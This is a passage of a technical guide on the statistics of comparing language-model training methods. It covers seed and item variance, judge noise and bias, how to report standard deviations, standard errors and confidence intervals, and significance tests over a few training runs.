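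Pairing works even better when combined with repeated answers, because most of the noise left after pairing is often answer noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models near 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

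Sharing a decoding seed gives both models the same random numbers, but once their texts differ, those numbers pick unrelated words. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) found no evident benefit from sharing the seed when comparing two fine-tuned models. Depending on the source of the questions, the models agreed on 69–88% of items with a shared seed and 66–82% with different seeds.

### Runs, items and answers in one formula

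A method's mean score also depends on which training runs happened. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates training seeds, test maps and repeated evaluations for small agents that navigate grid worlds. The same formula works for language models. If researchers train R independent runs and test each on the same n items with k answers per item:

variance of the mean = V_run / R + V_item / n + V_run×item / (R · n) + V_answer / (R · n · k)

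V_run, the seed variance, measures how much runs differ in overall ability. V_item now measures how much items differ in difficulty for the method, averaged over runs. V_run×item covers cases where one run is better at some items and another run is better at others.

More runs reduce every term except V_item / n, and more items reduce every term except V_run / R. Extra answers affect only the last term. The table uses invented but plausible values for a method with 50% accuracy and a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points. The four middle columns are variances in squared percentage points.

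| Design | Run | Item | Run × item | Answer | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 500 items, 1 answer | 2.25 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.7 points |
| 1 run, 500 items, 8 answers | 2.25 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.3 points |
| 1 run, 5,000 items, 1 answer | 2.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.7 points |
| 5 runs, 500 items, 1 answer | 0.45 | 2.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.8 points |

With a single run, even an endless test would leave an error of 1.5 points.

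For a gap between two methods on the same items, the shared difficulty cancels. If the other variances are the same for both methods and the runs are independent:

variance of the gap = 2 · V_run / R + V_method×item / n + 2 · V_run×item / (R · n) + 2 · V_answer / (R · n · k)

V_method×item is the variance across items of the true difference between the methods. It is small if the same items are hard for both. Seed variance is added once for each method and doesn't cancel in the difference, so run-to-run variance often matters more for a gap between methods than for a single score. Reveron-Fonseca drops the item term for agents that share a set of maps, which is right for a claim about those maps, but the variance for a claim about new items must still include V_method×item / n.

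Under the formula, the standard deviation across five runs tested on the same 500 items includes seed variance and some answer noise, but not the item error that the runs share. Wang makes this point about both training seeds and training curves. Item error and training variation can differ a lot in size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts the item sampling error on its 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points, slightly above the simple formula's maximum of ±3.1, and found training variation about twice as large.

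Answer noise can also be mistaken for a training effect, especially in results for individual items. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), an RLVR study, grouped problems by how often a model solved them in 32 attempts. The problems in a given group varied between models trained with different seeds, but testing one unchanged model twice reproduced about 81% of that variation.

### Decoding seeds on small mathematics tests

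Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The models' developers had trained them for mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on worked solutions, so these are not RLHF results. The team ran each model with 20 decoding seeds, changing only the sampled answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, but much less on MATH-500.

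The paper's text describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but 15 is too high. With 30 independent answers, the standard deviation from sampling is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in the paper's table of AIME 2024 results, based on ten seeds per model, is 8.9. The 15 points are more likely the difference between a model's best and worst scores.

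Even so, the noise was large enough to undermine published claims. The reported gains for Open-RS, three models trained by reinforcement learning from a 1.5B DeepSeek model, were 10–15% on several tests. In the re-evaluation, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, derived from the same starting model, showed a larger gain, scoring 37.0%. Moving a model to a different computing cluster also changed its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

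Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten decoding seeds for tests this small. Averaging over seeds reduces the variance from sampling answers but not the variance from the choice of problems. The DeepSeek model's standard deviation across decoding seeds was 4.8 points, a variance of 23. At 28.7% accuracy on 30 problems, the simple binomial formula gives a total variance of 68, so about 45 comes from the choice of problems. Ten seeds reduce the sampling variance from 23 to 2.3, but the total standard error falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points. For a claim about competition problems in general, adding problems would help much more than adding seeds.

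Decoding seeds can also be mistaken for training seeds. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preference method called RePO and compares it with DPO and others. Its main mathematics results use greedy decoding. An appendix on statistical reliability adds means, standard deviations and 95% intervals over seeds 41 to 45. These seeds vary only the answers sampled from finished models at a temperature of 0.7, but they could be mistaken for five training runs per method.

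On AMC 2023, the 1.7B RePO model averaged 33.0% (interval 27.0 to 39.0) and the DPO model averaged 25.0% (interval 20.1 to 29.9). These figures support only the claim that this RePO model solves more of these 40 problems than this DPO model when sampling at this temperature. Under greedy decoding, the DPO model scored higher, at 32.5% against 30.0%, a difference of one problem.

The intervals leave out item sampling error. Including it with the same calculation as before would widen RePO's interval from about ±6 points to ±12. This error matters less on larger tests such as GSM8K, where RePO's lead over DPO, 79.3% to 76.1%, is better evidence about the two models. But no decoding interval can show whether RePO would win again after retraining, because it doesn't include V_run. It also can't correct for uneven tuning. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues searched for good training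 settings only for RePO and its variant, and gave them a learning rate ten times that of the other methods.

A narrow interval from repeatedly sampling one model could mislead readers about how much scores vary between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) trained models to imitate corrected solutions rather than training them on human preferences, and runs with three different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Repeated sampling from one finished model typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points on the larger tests.

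### Judges and win rates

The judge also adds noise. A language model judge can score the same output differently on a second reading, and two judges can rank the same systems differently. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 judgments by nine language models, repeating each judgment three times. At first the repeats were nearly useless because the service that ran the judges had stored its earlier replies, and 99.8% of repeats came back identical. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

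For a panel of J judges, the variance formula needs further terms. The most important is V_method×judge / J, which accounts for judges differing in which methods they favour. It doesn't contain n, so more prompts can't reduce it. For example, in Kim and colleagues' results on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts scored out of 10, GPT-4.1 scored the 1.7B KTO model above RePO, 6.92 to 6.88, while GPT-5.1 scored RePO higher, 5.43 to 5.32. The term applies if the judge stands in for people or for judges in general, but not if the claim is only about GPT-4.1's preferences.

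Anand found the problem serious when judges scored each output from 0 to 5. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points at the benchmarks' usual sizes, while the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28. Those thresholds are somewhat too high because the panel included a deliberately weak judge. When judges instead picked the better of two outputs, their disagreement about systems almost vanished, and one judge was enough.

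When a judge picks between two outputs, their order affects the choice. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 points more often when the judge saw it first than when the judge saw it second. If the same system always went first, two equally good systems would score about 54% and 46%, ties aside. Adding prompts would reduce the random error but not this bias. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging cancels the bias if it is equally strong for both systems. Random ordering removes it on average but leaves extra noise. The bias is larger than the median gain in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected, and 70% of those gains were too small to detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes.

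Judging in both orders also produces ties, since a judge may choose whichever output comes first both times. Papers handle ties differently, which changes both the win rate and its error. With 500 prompts split into 45% wins, 20% ties and 35% losses, counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 55%. The variance per prompt is 0.45 · 1² + 0.20 · 0.5² − 0.55² = 0.1975, so the standard error is 2.0 points. The formula for binary scores would give 2.2 points, and Miller notes that it tends to overstate the error for fractional scores. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 56.3% on 400 prompts, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Win rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers handle ties the same way.

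Length bias is a particular problem for RLHF because some methods teach models to write longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. AlpacaEval 2, a common judged test, reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the result if both outputs were equally long. In Kim and colleagues' 1.7B results, RePO led KTO by 43.7% to 38.9% on the raw measure but by 36.6% to 34.7% after length control. At 4B, length control reduced the lead from 4.3 points to 2.8. On Arena-Hard, another judged test, KTO led at both sizes. More prompts and training runs would make the estimates of these gaps more precise without removing the effect of length, and repeated runs can make a length advantage look like a reliable improvement in quality.

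## Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Repeating training runs doesn't help readers much if they can't tell what the number after the ± means. Li's three repaired DPO runs at 1.5B scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22 on GSM8K, with a mean of 49.08. A paper could correctly follow that mean with ± 0.75 (the standard deviation, or SD), ± 0.43 (the standard error, or SE) or ± 1.85 (half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or CI). Li reports ± 0.61, which is the SD calculated with a different formula.

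### Three questions about the same runs

The SD answers the question "how much will my next run differ from the average?" For n runs with scores xᵢ and mean x̄:

SD = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The SD for the DPO runs is 0.75 points. Training more runs gives a better estimate of the SD but doesn't reduce it, because the spread is a property of the method in that setting.

The SE answers "how far is my average likely to be from the average over all possible runs?"

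SE = SD / √n

For the three DPO runs, the standard error is 0.75/√3 = 0.43 points. Unlike the SD, it shrinks with more runs, and quadrupling the number of runs halves it.

A confidence interval answers "which values of the true mean are compatible with these runs?"

95% CI = x̄ ± t · SD / √n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Because the SD is only an estimate, t is larger than the familiar 1.96, and for three runs it is 4.30. The interval for DPO is 49.08 ± 1.85, or 47.2 to 50.9. The 95% means that if many teams each trained three runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. This assumes independent runs whose scores roughly follow a bell curve.

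The confidence interval is a range for the mean, though people sometimes read it as a forecast for the next run. A 95% range for one further run must also allow for that run's own deviation, so its half-width is t · SD · √(1 + 1/n). For DPO, this half-width is 3.7 points, so the next run could plausibly score anywhere from 45.4 to 52.8.

All three quantities leave out most of the item sampling error when the runs share the same test questions.

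### Dividing by n or by n − 1

Some papers and programs divide the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. That gives the spread of the scores in hand, which is fine if those runs are the only ones of interest. As an estimate of how future runs will vary, it is too small, because the sample mean always sits in the middle of the runs that produced it. If μ is the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

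On average, the first term on the right is n times the true variance and the second is the true variance itself. The sum of squares therefore averages n − 1 times the true variance, so dividing it by n − 1 gives an estimate that equals the true variance on average. Dividing by n instead lowers the SD by 29% with two runs, 18% with three and 5% with ten.

Li mixes the two formulas. The figures for the five methods retrained after the seed repair divide by n. The figure for SGRPO, whose three runs scored 57.47, 57.92 and 58.61, divides by n − 1. Putting all six methods on the same footing gives:

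| Method at 1.5B | Mean | Printed ± | SD with n − 1 | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 56.6 to 59.4 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 52.6 to 56.2 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 51.6 to 52.9 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 1.25 | 45.8 to 56.5 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 47.2 to 50.9 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.26 | 33.2 to 44.1 |

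None of Li's main conclusions depends on whether the SD is calculated by dividing by n or by n − 1, but the choice matters more with two runs. At 3B, DPO scored 16.45 and 12.43, which Li reports as 14.44 ± 2.01. Dividing by n − 1 instead gives an SD of 2.84. With two runs, dividing by n always gives half the difference between the scores, which is also the SE. A reader who took 2.01 for an ordinary SD and divided it by √2 would get an SE of 1.42 instead of the correct 2.01.

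Software defaults make it easy to mix standard deviations (SDs) that divide by n with SDs that divide by n − 1. NumPy's standard deviation function divides by n by default, while pandas's divides by n − 1. A published SD that divides by n can be converted to the n − 1 form by multiplying it by √(n/(n − 1)).

### How wide the interval is with a few runs

With a handful of runs, the 95% confidence interval is much wider than an SE bar. If a paper prints an SD, multiplying it by the number in the third column of the table gives the half-width of the interval. The last two columns show how often a bar of ±1 SE or ±1.96 SE would contain the true mean if the scores were normally distributed.

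| Runs | Half-width of 95% interval, in SEs | Half-width, in SDs | ±1 SE contains the mean | ±1.96 SE contains the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 63% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 66% | 92% |

With three runs, the 95% interval is 4.3 times as wide as an SE bar. For the same SD, going from two runs to three makes the interval about 3.6 times narrower, while going from five to ten makes it only 1.7 times narrower. Two runs can give a very imprecise estimate of the mean. For Li's two DPO runs at 3B, the 95% interval for mean accuracy is 14.4 ± 25.5, which extends from −11% to 40%.

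Miller's rule of ±1.96 SE is for tests with many questions, where the small-sample correction is negligible. If researchers apply it to three training runs, their "95%" interval misses the true mean about one time in five.

Bootstrapping the runs doesn't solve this either. Of the 27 equally likely ways to redraw three runs with replacement, one (3.7%) picks the lowest score three times. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so the usual bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if the scores have a symmetric distribution.

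### How uncertain the SD is

The reason for these wide intervals is that a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true SD extends from

SD · √( (n − 1) / χ²(0.975) ) to SD · √( (n − 1) / χ²(0.025) )

where χ²(q) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls with probability q.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance that the estimate is less than half the true SD |
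|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1% |

The intervals are lopsided, and the true SD could be far above the estimate. The three DPO runs at 1.5B have an SD of 0.75 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.7. In Li's separate set of DPO variants, plain DPO at the same size has an SD of 2.27 over five seeds, which is three times as large but still within that interval. The comparison is imperfect because many runs in that set may have been copies of each other.

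Papers often use SDs like these to rank methods by stability. If two methods have the same true SD and each is run three times, the chance that one estimated SD is at least r times the other is 2/(1 + r²). One estimate will therefore be at least double the other 40% of the time, and at least triple it 20% of the time.

Li calls IPO the most stable method because its SD is the lowest and KTO's is about eight times as high. If two methods chosen in advance were equally stable, a ratio that large would have a 3% chance of arising. But Li compares an extreme pair out of the ten that five methods make, so the evidence is weaker than it would be for a pair chosen in advance. Li's suggestion that DPO is less stable at 3B than at 1.5B has even less support, because it relies on two runs at one scale and three at the other.

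If several methods have similar spreads, researchers can pool them by averaging their variances. Five methods with three runs each provide ten degrees of freedom instead of two, which narrows the 95% range for the SD to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. For Li's five retrained methods, the pooled SD is 1.46 points. Pooling would make IPO look less stable than it does from its own runs alone, and KTO more stable. The results therefore depend on whether the methods share a spread, and three runs per method are too few to tell.

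### Why overlapping bars are not a test

Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their error bars overlap, but whether this works depends on what the bars represent and how many runs they are based on. The table covers the case where two methods have the same SD and their bars just touch. It gives the p-value for the gap between the methods, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if they were equally good.

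| Bars that just touch | 3 runs per method | 10 runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 SE | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ±1 SD | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The same plot can show little evidence of a difference or overwhelming evidence, depending on whether its error bars are standard deviations, standard errors (SEs) or confidence intervals. SE bars are the most likely to produce false confidence, because readers may take space between two bars as proof of a difference. When the bars just touch, the means are 2 SEs apart. The standard error of that difference is √2 SEs, because it combines the uncertainty of both means, so the difference is only 1.4 times its own standard error.

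Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap a little even when a test finds a difference at the 5% level. In Li's results, the intervals for SFT and IPO overlap between 52.6 and 52.9, yet a t-test on the six scores gives a p-value below 0.03. This can happen because each interval shows the uncertainty of one mean, while the claim is about the difference between two means. University of Edinburgh course notes on error bars point out that one can be sure of the order of two models without knowing precisely how good either is. This is especially true when the two models' scores are paired on the same test.

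In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, who works on AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, discusses research on how people misread error bars. He writes that a bar of ±1 SE has about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but people treat it as nearly certain to do so. The 68% applies to large samples, and with three training runs the chance drops to 58%. Arawjo also notes that 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so people who wait for a clear separation are being stricter than they realise. He links this extra strictness to 2005 work by Belia and colleagues.

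Arawjo also describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher, published in 2014, on error bars drawn over bar charts. Viewers thought a value below the top of the coloured bar was more likely than a value the same distance above it. They also treated the end of the error bar as a sharp cutoff, with values either inside or outside the margin of error. Viewers drew more accurate conclusions from plots that fade out gradually.

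Arawjo proposes a version for AI evaluations that is solid across the 95% interval and fades towards the 99% and 99.9% intervals. This should work well for large tests, but with three training runs the 99.9% interval extends 18 SDs on either side of the mean (nearly 14 points for Li's DPO runs), so the fade would fill much of the chart.

### What papers and laboratories print

Many papers report no error bars. Arawjo cites a count of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% ran any statistical test. The count covers benchmark papers in general, so the rate could differ among papers that compare RLHF methods. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that the statistical tools already exist but that researchers have adopted them unevenly.

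When laboratories do show error bars, they often leave out what the bars mean. Arawjo gives several examples:

- Anthropic described its bars as the result of bootstrap sampling within problems, without specifying whether they showed an SE or an interval, or at what confidence level.
- Scale AI printed a mean and a ± figure without a label, and its full leaderboard called the figure a "range".
- Epoch AI labelled its bars as SEs, but only in two views of its interactive chart.
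- Google DeepMind reported accuracy with SEs for a mathematics system.
- METR was the only organisation he found that plotted labelled 95% intervals, though it drew them so faintly that they were hard to see.

These error bars describe the results of finished models, so they leave out seed variance even when they are labelled correctly. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, but Miller argues that they were probably too narrow for tests with grouped questions and too wide for tests that award partial credit.

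Papers on preference training more often repeat their runs, but problems can arise when they analyse the results. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) propose CU-DPO, a form of DPO that builds preference pairs from graded scores for solution quality, where standard DPO for reasoning tends to use right-or-wrong labels. They trained seven base models with three seeds each and tested them on three mathematics datasets, with SDs between 0.3 and 0.5 points. In an appendix, they divide the mean gain by the SD, call the result a signal-to-noise ratio, and report values from 9.8 to 15.2 as confirmation that training variance does not explain the gains.

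Gain divided by SD is a reasonable measure of the size of an improvement relative to the spread of runs. It doesn't measure certainty, because it would be about the same for three runs or three hundred. Any error in the estimated SD also carries over to the ratio. If the true SD were 6.3 times the estimate, which three runs can't rule out, a ratio of 9.8 would fall to 1.6.

Mohsin and colleagues also ran paired t-tests of CU-DPO against ordinary DPO for all 21 combinations of model and dataset. The t-statistics range from 14.6 to 18.6, and the paper lists every p-value as below 0.0001. But each test has only three pairs of runs, and therefore two degrees of freedom, which puts the p-values between 0.003 and 0.005. A p-value of 0.0001 would require a t-statistic of about 100. None of the 21 results meets the paper's threshold of 0.0024, which corrects for multiple tests.

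The mistake affects the stated strength of the evidence, but the gains may well be real. For the 8B DeepSeek model on the DeepMath dataset, CU-DPO scored 69.8 ± 0.3 and ordinary DPO 65.3 ± 0.4. Converting those SDs into 95% intervals gives 69.1 to 70.5 and 64.3 to 66.3, which are well apart.

The untrained models in the same table have scores such as 64.2 ± 0.0. The zero is accurate only as a measure of run-to-run variation, since these models involve no training and greedy decoding involves no sampling. It can look like a perfect measurement, but with 150 test problems per dataset, the item sampling error is close to 4 points. The score of 64.2 is also puzzling, because one pass over 150 problems can produce 96 correct answers (64.0%) or 97 (64.7%), but nothing in between. Partial credit or a different number of problems could explain it, and reporting the number of correct answers would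 let readers check.

### What conferences ask for

Conference rules now address some of these problems. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that lack its checklist. In the item on statistical significance, authors must answer whether their error bars are "suitably and correctly defined". Under the guidelines for this item, they should make clear whether a bar is an SD or an SE of the mean, which sources of variation it covers, how they calculated it and what they assumed. They may use bars of one SD or SE ("1-sigma") if they label them, but should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

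One instruction is that authors who haven't checked that their errors are normally distributed should call a bar "2-sigma" rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. This is sensible, because "96%" is a claim about how often the interval is right, while "2-sigma" only describes how the bar was calculated. The interval's coverage also depends on the number of runs. With three runs, a bar of ±2 SE contains the true mean only 82% of the time, even when the scores are exactly normally distributed.

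The guidelines for this item don't ask for the number of runs, which a reader needs to convert an SD into an SE or a confidence interval. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* does ask for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, as well as a clear definition of the statistics. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) of NAACL, a language processing conference, also asks for the number of runs, along with summary statistics such as "mean, variance, error bars, etc." That wording lets authors choose among quantities with different meanings.

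None of this requires anyone to repeat a run. NeurIPS accepts "no" as a checklist answer if the authors justify it, and its example of a justification is that error bars would take too much compute. The 2022 version had the same example. For RLHF at large model sizes, that will often be true. Readers can then learn from the checklist that seed variance is missing, but not how large it is.

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, thinks the NeurIPS rules have gone too far. In 2021 the item was a single question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. The 2023 version added statistical significance, and the 2024 version added the detailed guidelines. Recht thinks the original question was reasonable, since it is worth knowing whether a randomised algorithm gives stable results. He considers the later additions arbitrary and writes that nobody has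 explained how they improve papers. He also argues that many of the field's big advances came from researchers' sense of what would work, with little help from statistics. On a test with 15 questions, he would rather look at the answers than compute a standard error.

Recht's argument is strongest for claims that something is possible. If a model solves a problem that no model had solved before, one success is enough. But claims that one alignment method is better than another concern averages over runs, and the gaps are often no larger than the spread. For these claims, whether a two-point lead is meaningful can depend on whether the error bar is an SD or an SE. His advice to look at the answers still works well for training runs, since three scores are easy to read.

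### Choosing what to print

SD bars are useful because they show how much a method's results vary from run to run. A developer who plans to train one model can use the SD to estimate how far that model might fall from the average. The SD also estimates the same quantity whether a paper reports three runs or thirty, whereas SEs and confidence intervals shrink as the number of runs grows. Readers can also use the SD to plan their own experiments.

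The case for intervals is that papers mostly make claims about averages. An SD bar doesn't show how uncertain the average is unless the reader knows the number of runs and converts the SD to an SE. An interval accounts for both the number of runs and the extra uncertainty of a small sample. Arawjo favours 95% intervals as the default for plots for similar reasons, though he thinks papers should report SEs too. Miller prefers to print the SE in parentheses under each score, next to the number of questions, so that readers can calculate intervals themselves. That works for large tests, but with only three training runs, readers would also have to know to multiply the SE by 4.3 instead of 1.96.

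When comparing methods, the confidence interval for the difference between them matters most, because it spares readers from judging overlap by eye. Each method's SD is still useful alongside it. An SE bar alone is hard to defend when there are only a few runs, because it is shorter than an SD or confidence interval bar and easier to misread than either.

With up to about ten runs, though, it is best to print every score. Three scores take up hardly more room than a mean and a ± figure, and readers can calculate any of the quantities above from them. Readers can also see problems that a summary hides. Identical scores may mean that the seed has no effect, and one very low score may mean that a run collapsed. A chart can show the same information with a dot for each run. The mixture of formulas could be found and corrected only because Li listed the score for each seed.

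A full entry for Li's DPO result at 1.5B might read: "49.58, 49.43, 48.22 (three training seeds, 1,319 GSM8K questions, greedy decoding); mean 49.08, SD 0.75 (n − 1), 95% t-interval over training runs 47.2 to 50.9."

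## Testing whether one method beats another

A p-value is the probability that two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers can see how large such chance gaps are by retraining one method and changing only the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes the spread of its repeated runs as the result of "doing nothing at all", with which every measured effect must be compared. Before those runs, the project had in effect been comparing its recipe changes with zero.

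Most researchers call a gap significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If the test works as intended, they will wrongly find a difference in about 5% of comparisons between equally good methods. The chance that two methods are equally good also depends on how plausible a difference was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean that chance is 3%. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gap, since even a tiny gap can be significant if the runs vary little.

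### Welch's t-test over runs

Welch's t-test suits two sets of independent runs. Its inputs are each method's mean x̄, standard deviation s and number of runs n:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )

This is the gap divided by its standard error. The p-value comes from a t-distribution with the following degrees of freedom:

df = ( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )² / ( (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) )

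Li compared 20 DPO variants at 1.5B, with five runs each. ORPO had the highest mean on GSM8K, 53.89 (SD 0.60), while ordinary DPO scored 49.76 (SD 2.27). Li reports the gap as 4.12 points, though the rounded means differ by 4.13.

- Standard error: √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5) = √(0.072 + 1.031) = 1.05 points
- t = 4.12 / 1.05 = 3.9
- df = 1.103² / (0.072²/4 + 1.031²/4) = 4.6
- p = 0.013
- 95% interval for the gap: 4.12 ± 2.65 × 1.05, or 1.3 to 6.9 points

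Almost all the uncertainty comes from DPO's five runs, so all ten runs together provide only slightly more than the four degrees of freedom that DPO's runs provide alone. Student's t-test, which assumes that both methods have the same spread, would use eight degrees of freedom and give a p-value of 0.004. That p-value is too low if the true spreads differ.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests in simulations with 2 to 100 runs per method and recommended Welch's t-test. Its false positive rate could still reach about 10% when one method's scores had a long tail on one side, however many runs there were. The rate also rose when there were fewer than ten runs and the scores had two peaks, such as those of a method that sometimes collapses. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold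 of 0.01 in doubtful cases.

Researchers often use a rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, when scores don't follow a bell curve. Colas and colleagues found that this can make matters worse when the two methods' scores have differently shaped distributions, because the false positive rate can then be very high and in some cases grows with the number of runs.

A t-test can't show whether runs are duplicates or share a reward model, so researchers need to check for both before relying on its p-value.

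### Matching runs by seed

If run 1 of method A has something in common with run 1 of method B, researchers can test the differences within pairs. With n pairs, a mean difference d̄ and a standard deviation of differences s_d:

t = d̄ / ( s_d / √n ), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Matching helps when a seed that is good for one method is also good for the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, writes the benefit in terms of the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores across seeds. If both methods have the same SD:

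SE(matched) = SE(unmatched) · √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.75 halves the standard error, a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it. Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 seeds in an economic simulator, where artificial households respond to a learned tax policy. The correlations were probably high because the seed determined which of a few broad policies training settled into, and the change under study only adjusted that policy.

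Matching halves the t-test's degrees of freedom, so Sharma's claim that it does no harm when the correlation is zero is true of the standard error but not of the confidence interval. With equal SDs, matching narrows the 95% interval only if the correlation is above about 0.58 with three runs per method, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten.

In Li's repaired runs at 1.5B, SFT beat DPO by 4.32, 5.76 and 5.76 points on the three seeds. Matching the runs by seed lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.60 to 0.48, but it also cuts the degrees of freedom from 4 to 2, so the 95% interval widens from 5.3 ± 1.7 to 5.3 ± 2.1 and the p-value rises from 0.0009 to 0.008. For KTO and SimPO, whose scores happened to move in opposite directions across seeds, matching raises the p-value from 0.002 to 0.034. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation, so researchers have to decide whether to match based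 on the design of the experiment. If they compute both p-values and report the smaller one, they will get too many false positives.

A shared starting model is a better reason to expect two methods' results to be correlated than a shared seed number. The seed is a weak reason because PPO uses most of its random draws to generate text and DPO generates none, so the same seed has different effects in the two programs. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 BERT models on text with swapped gender pronouns, then compared each model with its earlier version. A measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this step and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. Although these ranges overlap, the average reduction of 0.162 within pairs was clear (p = 0.001). An RLHF team could make similar paired comparisons by training several SFT models and applying both methods to each.

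Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, provide a recent example of a matched test. Their subject is training models to handle long documents, which isn't RLHF. Their method repeatedly selects new training data using the current model, and the older method, EntropyLong, selects all the data once. They trained a 3B Qwen model with each method on three seeds and tested it on RULER, a long-document benchmark, without any randomness in the answers:

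| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntropyLong | 74.93 | 75.15 | 74.84 | 74.97 |
| PolicyLong | 76.67 | 76.60 | 76.65 | 76.64 |
| Difference | 1.74 | 1.45 | 1.81 | 1.67 |

The differences between matched runs have an SD of 0.19, so the standard error is 0.11 and t is 15.1 with two degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.004 and the 95% interval is 1.19 to 2.14. The gap is convincing because the worst PolicyLong run beat the best EntropyLong run by 1.45 points, about nine times the larger of the two methods' SDs. The standard error would have been slightly smaller without matching, at 0.09, because EntropyLong's best seed was PolicyLong's worst.

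### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares two methods without assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. If both methods produce the same distribution of scores, every way of dividing the scores into two groups is equally likely. Researchers compute the gap between the groups for every division. The p-value is the share of divisions, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap.

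With three runs per method, a permutation test considers the 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups of three. If every A run beats every B run, only the actual split and its mirror image have a gap that large between the groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per method, there are 252 splits and the minimum is about 0.008.

With matched runs, researchers instead either keep or flip the sign of each difference, which gives 2ⁿ equally likely patterns for n pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses this test with up to 32 seeds and states its assumption that the differences are symmetric around zero if there is no effect. Equal means don't guarantee this symmetry, because one method could usually win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot.

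| Runs per method | Smallest p, unmatched | Smallest p, matched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

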